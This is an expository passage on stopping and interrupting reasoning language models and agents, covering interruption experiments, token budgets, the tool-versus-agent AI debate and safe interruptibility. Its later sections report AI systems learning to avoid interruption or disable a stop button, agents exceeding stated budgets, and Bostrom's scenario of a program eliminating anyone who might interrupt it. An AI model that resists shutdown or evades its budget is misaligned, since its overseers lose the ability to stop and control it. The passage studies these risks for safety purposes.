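Lan and colleagues' NoGo player and the Go program Erica, both described earlier, also improved greatly by using their time better, without any change in selection. The NoGo player won 61 per cent of its games against its original version, close to the 64 per cent in Hay and colleagues' experiment, where both selection and stopping changed. The games and opponents differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results give no sign that selection is much more important than stopping.

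The second half of the inference has better support, because selection and stopping need different information. To select a step, a program only has to rank the steps, and the ranking stays the same if all its estimates of value are ten times too high. To stop at the right time, it has to compare the value of the next step with what is lost by waiting. The same error would then make it run 23 seconds too long on a problem where quality follows 1 − e^(−0.1t). Tolpin and Shimony thought their estimates too crude to use for stopping, yet they gave the best selection in their tests. For a program like theirs, a total amount of computation set by the user may be better than a stopping rule of its own.

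The two decisions also affect each other. In the repair example, improving only the total from 8 seconds adds 0.086, improving only the split adds 0.065, and improving both adds 0.161, slightly more than the sum. The best total is also a second shorter with the better split. So a user who has learned how long to let a program run may need to reconsider that time after an update improves how the program uses it.

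How much control the user has also depends on what the total covers. If it covers a whole game, as in the earlier tests against the clock, the program decides when to stop on each move as part of dividing the total among moves. In Hay and colleagues' Go program, the cost of a simulation now is the value of having one more simulation later, so the user doesn't need to state a cost of time.

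## Can reasoning language models be stopped at any time?

A reasoning language model writes a chain of reasoning before it answers. It writes one token at a time, so its running time can be measured in tokens. A user can interrupt the model by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer. A token limit set beforehand is a contract if the model is given the limit and can adjust its reasoning to fit. Otherwise, the limit works like an interruption at a time known only to the user.

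To interrupt a model, the program that runs it stops generation, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and lets the model write its answer. The program can also do this on a copy of the text while the original reasoning continues, so users can see a provisional answer without ending the run.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model Qwen3-32B must find Allen's age in ten years. The model's full reasoning took 1,060 tokens. With no reasoning, or with 128 tokens, it answered 99, which is Allen's age now. It answered 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109, the correct answer, after 512. Two later checks also gave 109, so the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer.

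### Interrupting the reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions on open models, which anyone can download and run. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems), the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a much harder mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). For each question, they let the model finish once to measure the length of its reasoning, then cut the reasoning off after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of that length.

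For a hard interrupt, they closed the reasoning and either let the model answer freely or started the answer in the required format, so that the model had to give its result at once. Accuracy mostly rose with the length of the reasoning, so the models behaved almost like interruptible algorithms. The main exception was Magistral, which on some tasks was slightly more accurate when interrupted late than when it ran to the end. These accuracies are averages over many questions, but a user who interrupts on a single question gets an answer that is either right or wrong, as in the example of Allen's age.

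Interrupting the models didn't always stop their reasoning. When they were interrupted early on the harder tasks, they sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they often continued reasoning in code comments, even when they had to begin the code immediately.

A user may therefore save much less time than expected. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. Stopping the reasoning after 1,000 tokens should reduce the total from 10,500 to 1,500, a saving of 86 per cent. But if the answer grows tenfold, to 5,000 tokens, the total is 6,000 and the saving is only 43 per cent. Graphs that plot accuracy against reasoning tokens alone omit this extra work, which makes early interruptions look better than they are. Capping the answer's length prevents the problem. Dong and colleagues, for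 example, allowed at most 48 tokens for each provisional answer.

Wu and colleagues also tried a soft interrupt, a request to answer faster, sent while the model was still reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually shortened their reasoning, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy barely fell on the easy tasks, but it fell by up to 30 per cent on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Most of the new errors came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model ended its reasoning almost immediately after the request and gave a wrong answer.

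Panic was most common when the request came early. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5 per cent of runs when the request came after 30 per cent of the reasoning, and in 4.6 per cent when it came after 90 per cent. When the request came late, the model sometimes used more tokens responding to it than it would have needed to finish. A user who needs an answer within a minute is therefore probably better off letting the model reason for most of that minute and then cutting it off than asking it to hurry.

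People also interrupt a model when they notice a mistake in their question. Wu and colleagues gave the models a changed version of a problem and corrected it during the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. Often the reasoning expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the uncorrected version. The researchers then added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the user had confirmed the change. This solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only partly on the harder tasks. When it works, correcting a run can take much less computing than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110 per cent of the tokens of an ordinary run, even after a late correction, whereas starting again could have taken nearly 200 per cent.

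The closed services that Wu and colleagues examined didn't let users interrupt the reasoning or add to it, so the researchers instead turned off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and asked it to write its reasoning in its answer. The same failures appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the test is weak evidence about how the service would respond to a real interruption.

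### Good answers at every budget

Truncation is also a simple way to make a performance profile. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* keeps only the first 200 tokens, say, of a finished chain of reasoning and asks the model for an answer based on those. Repeating this with 300, 400 and more tokens gives the quality at each budget without generating the reasoning again. Quality is the share of the user's requirements that the plan meets for travel planning, and the share of correct answers for mathematics and science questions.

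The paper summarises each profile in one number, the Anytime Index:

Index = Σ_t ½(Q*_t + Q*_(t+1)) (b_(t+1) − b_t) / ((b_T − b_1) Q_max).

Here b_1 to b_T are the budgets, Q_max is the highest score that any method reached, and Q*_t is the best score at any budget up to b_t. A model that gives good answers early gets a high index. But a lower score at a larger budget doesn't reduce the index, because it leaves Q*_t unchanged.

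That matters for some of the models in the paper. On AIME questions, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9 per cent accuracy over all budgets but finished at 32.0 per cent, with an index of 54.4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 43.5 per cent and finished at 28.4 per cent, with an index of 58.2. A user would have had to know when to stop the models to get the better scores.

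Examples in the prompt can reduce the decline. In the paper, these examples are pairs of reasoning texts cut to the same length, one that led to a good answer and one that led to a poor one. With them, GPT-OSS-120B's final score on GPQA rose from 44.3 to 69.4 per cent, and its average over all budgets rose from 51.5 to 66.2 per cent.

Developers can also train a model for interruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a complete chain up to some large limit, and only the final answer earns a reward. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, reward the answers at several budgets instead. The model learns to maximise

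J = E[ Σ_j P_j r(x, z_(≤b_j)) ],

where x is the question, z_(≤b_j) is the reasoning cut off at budget b_j, r is the reward for the answer the model gives from it, and P_j is the weight of that budget. Nobody tells the model when the cut will come, so this trains an interruptible algorithm.

Most of the experiments used budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. If all four have equal weight, an attempt that is wrong at 2,000 tokens but right at the other three receives a reward of 0.75. An attempt that is right only at 8,000 receives 0.25, although ordinary training would reward the two equally.

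The training method also has to work out which part of the reasoning deserves the credit. Budget relative policy optimization does this by comparing the rewards that follow each part with a baseline, an estimate of what to expect at that point. With m budgets, the baseline for the part that ends at budget j is

V = ((j − 1)/m) V₁ + ((m − j + 1)/m) V₂.

V₁ is calculated from the same attempt's scores at earlier budgets, with more weight on recent ones, and V₂ is the average over a group of attempts at the same question. An attempt has no earlier scores at the start, so the baseline depends entirely on V₂ then and mostly on V₁ later.

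Suppose half the attempts in the successful attempt's group above were right from 4,000 tokens on and none before. If the weight of earlier scores halves with each budget further back, the four quarters of the successful attempt's reasoning get credits of 0.38, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.06. Most of the credit goes to the part in which the right answer appeared and the part that led up to it, so the model gets little credit for continuing after that.

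Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. At every budget up to 8,000 tokens, it did better than the same model trained with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer, and its reasoning was shorter. A model with 7 billion parameters improved by up to about 5 percentage points. A version rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so part of the gain does not come from sampling different budgets. Qi and colleagues attribute that part to the new baseline and to training the model separately to summarise unfinished reasoning.

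*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026), a later paper with the same aim, criticizes the baseline for averaging within each budget and ignoring how results at different budgets are related. This criticism applies to V₂ but not to V₁, which uses the scores at earlier budgets.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Qi and colleagues assume that a model which summarises its reasoning perfectly cannot lose accuracy by reasoning longer, since it could always ignore the later reasoning. Real models often do lose accuracy, so they lack monotonicity.

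The largest declines come from experiments that force a model to continue by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise finish. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports one such test, in which accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens. A user who only sets an upper limit wouldn't cause this particular decline, because the model could still finish earlier. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also finds that longer reasoning lowers performance on simple tasks.

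Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found a much smaller decline on AIME questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 28.2 per cent at 500 tokens to 53.8 at 8,000 and 55.8 at 12,000, then fell to 54.9 at 16,000. Their counts of changed answers don't fit these figures. From 8,000 tokens on, they count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy, but it rose by about a point. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, though the diminishing returns are clear.

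To check whether forcing caused the lower accuracy, Zhou and colleagues looked at runs in which the model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced. Longer runs were less accurate among these too. But a model probably writes more on hard questions, which it would get wrong more often anyway, so this check doesn't rule out forcing as the cause.

Following a single run to see whether it loses a right answer is more informative. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Past the Answer* by asking models that reason about images for an answer after every step. Stopping each run at the first step that gave the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. No real program can use this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer.

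The rule also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once in 94 per cent of runs. But Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a right answer in 24 per cent of cases when they had to write the answer themselves, and in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice cases. Lucky guesses are rarer without a list of options, so luck probably isn't the main explanation. Existing methods for stopping early removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

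The salesman program avoids such losses by storing its shortest tour. A language model usually has no score as reliable as tour length for choosing which answer to keep. Programming is a partial exception, because a program can run each version of the code on test cases and keep the one that passes the most. The models may also contain a usable signal themselves. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models have an implicit signal for when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling their text hides it.

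### The same budget for every question

The best token budget differs greatly between questions. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A service could therefore improve accuracy with the same average number of tokens by using fewer on easy questions and more on hard ones.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, tested this with a budget of complete answers instead of tokens. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer is used. With a budget of 16 answers for four questions, the uniform method generates four for each. Nguyen's method first generates two for each question. If the answers match for two of the questions, it generates the remaining eight answers for the other two, which get six each in total.

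Across five models and five sets of questions, this method raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over a uniform budget of the same size. The largest gain on a single set was 5.5 points. The method helps most with small budgets of about four to eight answers per question.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the number of answers before the main run. Using training questions, they find the number b that maximises

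Acc(x, b) − λC(b),

where Acc is the accuracy on question x, C is the cost and λ is a price for computing. Then they train a small program to predict this number from simple features of the question. A higher price never increases the average cost, so they can raise or lower λ until the average meets the user's budget. The user states a total, and the program turns it into a price that it applies to every question.

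Their largest reported gain, 12.8 per cent, overstates the benefit. It comes from Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, where the adaptive method generated more answers per question than the uniform one, 2.58 on average compared with two. Two answers are also no better than one in a vote, since the second can't outvote the first. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks the number of answers at random and averages 2.98. That method was right 51.5 per cent of the time, and the adaptive method 55.4 per cent.

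Dong and colleagues compare uniform and adaptive limits on the reasoning itself. Their uniform method cuts off every chain of reasoning at the same length. Their adaptive method prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points and stops when a small learned classifier predicts that stopping is safe. The classifier uses the model's confidence, whether its answer has stayed the same, and how often words such as "wait" appear. They judge the methods by how many tokens each saves while spoiling the answers to at most 5 per cent of all questions.

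| Test | Held equal | Ignoring the question | Adapting to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Qwen2.5-7B, five sets of questions | Four answers per question | 59.8% correct | 62.9% correct |
| Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, competition mathematics | At most about three answers per question | 53.4% correct | 57.5% correct |
| Dong and colleagues, average of 15 settings | At most 5% of questions spoiled | 20.5% of tokens saved | 22.7% of tokens saved |

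The average difference in the last row is small, but the difference varies widely between tasks. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the uniform budget saved 33.6 per cent of the tokens and the learned rule 50.6 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the same model saved 33.4 per cent with the uniform budget and 19.2 per cent with the learned rule. Simpler rules that use a single signal, such as confidence, did worse than the uniform budget in 13 of the 15 settings.

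A rule can also fail when the questions change. Dong and colleagues tested 44 cases where a method was set up on one kind of question and used on another, and in 18 of them it spoiled more than 5 per cent. They recommend testing both methods on a sample of the questions the service will get, then using the one that needs less computation.

Other controllers let the user set a penalty, λ, for each token. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) describes BELT, which estimates four probabilities from a model's internal activity: that the current answer is right, that the final answer will be right, that a right answer will appear later, and that the final answer will match the current one. A second, much smaller program uses these estimates to decide whether to stop. It maximises the chance of a right answer minus λ for each token used, which makes BELT a form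 of delegated stopping.

Suppose the current answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and 8,000 more tokens would raise that to 75 per cent. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the extra reasoning gains 0.15 for a total penalty of 0.08, so the program should continue. Doubling the penalty per token raises the total to 0.16, so the program should stop. Only the small program needs adjusting when the penalty changes, because the four probabilities don't depend on the penalty.

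On five sets of mathematics problems, BELT saved 41 per cent of the tokens with one model and 51 per cent with another, without lowering accuracy. Ni and colleagues measure these savings against letting the model finish. Giving every problem the same well-chosen token budget would probably have achieved some of the savings.

Trained stopping methods also now take less computation to run. *Settle* (2026) describes a method that decides when to stop without generating trial answers. On MATH-500, one version was about as accurate as DEER, an older method that checks the model's confidence in trial answers, and used 11.4 per cent fewer tokens.

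Letting the model divide the budget itself works less well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives models an exam with one token budget for all the questions, which vary in difficulty and points. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used too many tokens on the first ones and ignored the points. When told to plan, they spread the tokens more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth more points. So a user who sets one total for many questions may need a separate program to divide it.

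### Agents with a budget

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or running code. Its budget may limit the number of tool calls as well as tokens. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web search agents soon stopped improving as their tool-call budget grew, because they didn't take the budget into account. Continuously showing the agents how much remained made larger budgets useful, in effect letting them treat the budget as a contract.

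An agent that is told its budget may still exceed it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer calls when the stated price per call went up, but they systematically made more than they could afford, some even at prices above $50 per call. A user who needs a firm limit should therefore have the surrounding program block further calls, and also show the agent its remaining budget so that it isn't cut off unexpectedly halfway through a task.

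Agents can do better when they treat planning how to use their budget as a separate task. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests an agent that explicitly reasons about which work is worth doing next. With three leading models on four sets of tasks, this agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget under the same limits, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

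Methods for stopping a model's reasoning can also work for agents. Ni and colleagues trained BELT only on mathematics, then used it to limit how long an agent reasoned before each move in two text-based games. It did about as well as, or better than, controllers trained directly to maximise utility.

### What users can set

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) reports that, in late 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 can switch reasoning off or choose low, medium or high effort. Within an effort level, the model decides how much to reason and may skip reasoning entirely. Users can also cap the number of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no switch to turn reasoning off, but its most restrictive setting prevents reasoning before the answer. Qwen3, an open model, accepts a reasoning budget directly. Anyone running an open model on their own machine can interrupt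 it at any token.

An effort level is a looser instruction than a time limit. Barazandeh and colleagues asked Haiku to decide whether to accept a laboratory sample, reject it or continue working on it. Low effort reduced the average loss from bad decisions by 79 per cent compared with no reasoning. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable improvement, but high effort raised the time taken by the slowest 1 per cent of answers from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

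They also tested hard deadlines in a simulated laboratory that rejected the sample if no answer arrived in time. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the late answers were worth about five times as much as the ones that arrived on time. Haiku took longest on the samples where reasoning helped most, and none of its answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning met the deadline.

The average quality of the answers and the share that arrive in time can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all answers arrive in time, and an answer improves on automatic rejection by 0.2 on average. Multiplying the two gives an estimated benefit of 0.1 per sample. But if the answers that arrive in time gain 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35, the actual benefit is only 0.025. If the service allowed interruptions, the laboratory could ask for an answer just before the deadline and might recover some of the difference.

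A token limit doesn't determine the waiting time either, because a model's speed depends on how many people are using it. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. With 8 simultaneous requests, there was time for about 1,500 tokens, and 79 per cent of the reasoned answers arrived in time. With 56, there was time for about 600 tokens, and only 1.4 per cent arrived in time.

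## Does a user-held stopping decision keep a system a tool?

A user can limit how many tokens a language model generates or stop its reasoning early, even when the model is an agent that buys things or changes files. Whether this control makes the system safer is part of an older dispute about "tool AI", programs that compute answers and leave people to act on them.

### The dispute over tools and agents

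Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He described two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would do most to maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises "this calculation in a user-friendly manner", while the agent executes the action.

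Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all software, programmers could separate finding the best option from acting on it, so even a program far more intelligent than people could run as a tool.

Stopping, selection and allocation all belong to the first step, so this proposal doesn't concern them. Google Maps decides for itself how long to search, which roads to examine and how to divide its time, and Karnofsky still counts it as a tool.

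Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translation or engineering design, with no need for a single general agent. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service receives a text, returns a translation and is finished. Drexler argued that a system with such a task has no reason to protect itself or gather resources, whereas a system with open-ended goals might. His bounds limit how long a service runs and the total resources it can allocate, but they leave selection to the service.

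Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The economic reason is that people want results more than advice, and waiting for a person slows the work. The other is that a program that controls its own computation and learning gives better answers, even when people want only an answer.

This second argument has examples for all three decisions. For stopping, a neural network can learn "how long to keep computing" on each input. For allocation, an experiment that takes more measurements of whatever is hardest to estimate can be 50 per cent more efficient than one that divides them equally.

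The largest gains come from selection. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a metal part fails. It needs roughly 1,000 tests to find the limit to within a degree or so if it picks temperatures at random, but only 10 if it always tests the middle of the remaining range.

### A stop button doesn't make a tool

An interruptible algorithm is a partial answer to Gwern because someone other than the program can decide when it stops. In the metal example, a user could allow 12 tests and keep the whole hundredfold gain, since the program still chooses each temperature. Gwern also describes networks that concentrate on the hard parts of a problem "within a given computational budget", and someone outside the network can set that budget. A user who decides only when to stop therefore gives up only what the program would gain by making that decision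 better.

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, since it can then choose not to act. By the same argument, a program with its own stopping rule can do at least as well as a user if it can determine how long the user would have let it run. But one of the monitors in Larson and Sandholm's delivery problem stopped so badly that a fixed time did far better, and a program can't allow for a customer's telephone call that nobody has reported to it.

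However, giving the user the stopping decision doesn't turn an agent into a tool.

| Who decides when computing stops | The program displays its answer | The program acts on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Google Maps | An automatic trading program |
| The user | A chess engine after "go infinite" | A web agent with a stop button |

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by whether a system acts on its results or only reports them, while the anytime design concerns who decides when the system stops computing. A web agent with a stop button is still an agent until someone presses the button. How much protection the button gives depends on how much harm the agent can do before then.

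Choosing what to compute isn't always easy to distinguish from choosing how to act. When a chess engine selects its next step, it only chooses a position to examine. A web agent's next step may be a purchase or a message to a stranger, so an agent that selects its own steps also chooses its actions. The anytime design is therefore a much better answer to Gwern's argument against tool AIs for pure computation than for agents.

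Even Google Maps affects the world through the drivers who follow its directions, and Gwern points out that its routes can make traffic in an area worse.

### When another program holds the stop

Even when the stopping decision is separate from the solver, a program can make it instead of a person, as Concord's scheduler and the BELT controller for language models do. The solver works the same either way. But a solver and an automatic monitor together form a system that chooses its own running time, as Gwern recommends, although neither part does so alone.

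A user who delegates stopping still makes part of the decision. Suppose a delivery firm enters its computing cost, €10 an hour, into a monitor and sets it to continue as long as the estimated saving from the next hour is higher than that. The monitor estimates that each hour will save €12, but the real saving is €2. It runs for a 12-hour night, spending €120 to save €24. The firm stated its costs correctly and still lost €96, because the monitor overestimated the benefit. If the firm had also set a spending limit of €40, the run would have ended after four hours with a loss of €32.

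When a user delegates stopping to a program, the decision is still the user's if the user knows the penalty set for extra computing time and can change it or overrule the program. Similarly, an investor who tells a broker to sell some shares if the price falls below €50 has decided to sell, even if the investor is asleep when it happens, because the investor chose the rule, knows roughly what it will do and can cancel it. If the penalty is a default setting that the user has never seen, the decision is the provider's. The user also has little control if the program infers the penalty from past behaviour. For example, if someone once left a run going over lunch, the program might infer that they don't mind waiting.

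Gwern notes that a network trained only to avoid errors would spend as long as possible on every problem, so its developers have to penalize it for each step. The right penalty depends on the price of computing and on how much people value the results. Even fully automatic stopping therefore reflects a human judgement, though a developer may have made it a year earlier with other users in mind.

### What a time limit bounds

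A time limit caps how long a program runs. It also caps spending if the program uses a fixed number of machines at a fixed price. One machine at €3.60 an hour costs 6 cents a minute, but a program that can rent 1,000 such machines can spend €60 a minute. A user who wants to limit spending or total computation should therefore set that limit directly.

None of these limits controls what the program does while it runs. The program can delete a folder or send an email in less than a second. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. At that average rate, a ten-minute limit would still have allowed a loss of around $90 million.

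The effects of a short run can also last for years. Drexler's argument that a bounded service has no reason to protect itself depends on the time horizon of its task, meaning the period over which results count toward the system's objective, rather than on its running time. For a translation service that runs for an hour, nothing after the text is delivered counts. An investment program that runs for one second may be searching for whatever makes the most money over 20 years.

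A time limit doesn't make a program's advice safe to follow. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources, and points out that the tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable. The best plan may therefore give the tool a large part in carrying it out, and a user in a hurry might agree to that.

A deadline can even make a dangerous plan more attractive, because extra computers are especially useful to a program that is short of time. Gwern quotes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which a program looks for a plan likely to solve its problem in the time allowed. It finds one that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt.

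A limit on running time works only if something the program cannot change enforces it. To limit the results as well, the user has to restrict what the program can do, for example by letting it read files but not delete them.

### Learning to avoid interruption

A program that learns from experience may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for working outside is 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. An agent might also learn to disable the stop button.

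An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I(h) is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the button then works.

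Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of the next state s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

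Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

When an interruption forces an agent's next action, it affects Sarsa's value estimates but not Q-learning's. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a room without a stop button or 1 per step in a room with one. Without interruptions, the first room is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and the second is worth 2. If someone interrupts the agent in the second room at least half the time, that room is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still values it at 2. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it calculates its target with an action its own policy would have chosen.

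The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, which constant interruption could prevent, so the button must sometimes fail. Its reliability rises towards 100 per cent over time. For an idealised agent that can learn a very wide range of environments, Orseau and Armstrong have the button work with probability θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. With natural logarithms, it would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. But the agent makes a new random draw at each step, so holding the button down would almost always work within a few steps.

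Despite their similar names, a safely interruptible agent and an interruptible algorithm are different. The salesman program is an interruptible algorithm because it always has a complete tour to return. It can't learn to avoid being stopped because it doesn't learn. But a safely interruptible robot might drop a box when someone stops it, leaving no usable result.

Contract algorithms are almost the opposite of safely interruptible agents, because they have to plan for when they will stop. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this difficulty with a robot that is always shut down at 2 a.m. The robot should prepare its work for the shutdown without resisting it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Armstrong worked, recommended that agents shouldn't learn to plan around an emergency "off" mechanism. A user can follow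 this advice and still tell a program its ordinary deadline, as long as the emergency stop is separate.

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework for safe interruptibility, the stop signal can come from a person or from a program, such as one that detects when a robot is about to fall off a cliff.

### When competition favours automatic stopping

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps little if the other steps take most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. More generally, if computing takes time c and the person's response takes time h, removing the person makes the process faster by a factor of

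(c + h)/c.

If a trading program needs a millisecond and a person needs a second, including the person makes the decision take 1,001 times as long. If a solver plans deliveries for eight hours and a person then takes a minute to approve the plan, the whole process takes 1.002 times as long as it would without the person. Competition is therefore a strong reason to remove people from fast decisions, but hardly a reason to remove them from long runs, unless one person has to watch a great many of them.

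This calculation applies when the program has to wait for approval. A program with a stop button can trade at full speed while a supervisor watches, so the button reduces the firm's competitiveness by almost nothing. But the supervisor may press it too late, because noticing and understanding a problem can take many minutes. A trading firm therefore also needs an automatic stop, such as a rule that halts trading when losses reach a limit its managers have set.

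Automatic stopping is also better when people make the decision worse. Gwern describes this happening with move selection in advanced chess, where human players use engines during the game. At first the humans chose most of the moves, and later they chose among the engines' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even clicks on the wrong square. The human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Where programs become better than people at judging progress, users may likewise keep only the decisions they can make in advance, such as the total budget.

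Many users will also prefer not to decide. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday probably doesn't want to be asked when it should stop comparing flights. User demand is one reason AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this point, Gwern's prediction has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default.

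Drexler expects the pressure to be weaker for large decisions. Faster reactions can justify giving machines tactical control in markets and on battlefields. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate a machine's advice. On this view, a company might let programs decide when to end each of a thousand searches a day, while its managers decide whether to continue the project that needs those searches.

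Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Some companies nevertheless promise to keep the ability to stop their systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

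The code fits Microsoft's other statements. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejects the idea of an unlimited, highly autonomous system. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses whether its most advanced models could undermine human control to the point that nobody could reliably direct, modify or shut them down.

It is too early to tell whether the commitment will survive competition. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was still asking for feedback on the draft and hadn't yet used it in training. Accepting shutdown is also one of the easiest forms of user control to offer, since it doesn't slow a model down until someone uses it. A model could comply fully and still decide for itself how long to spend on every ordinary task.
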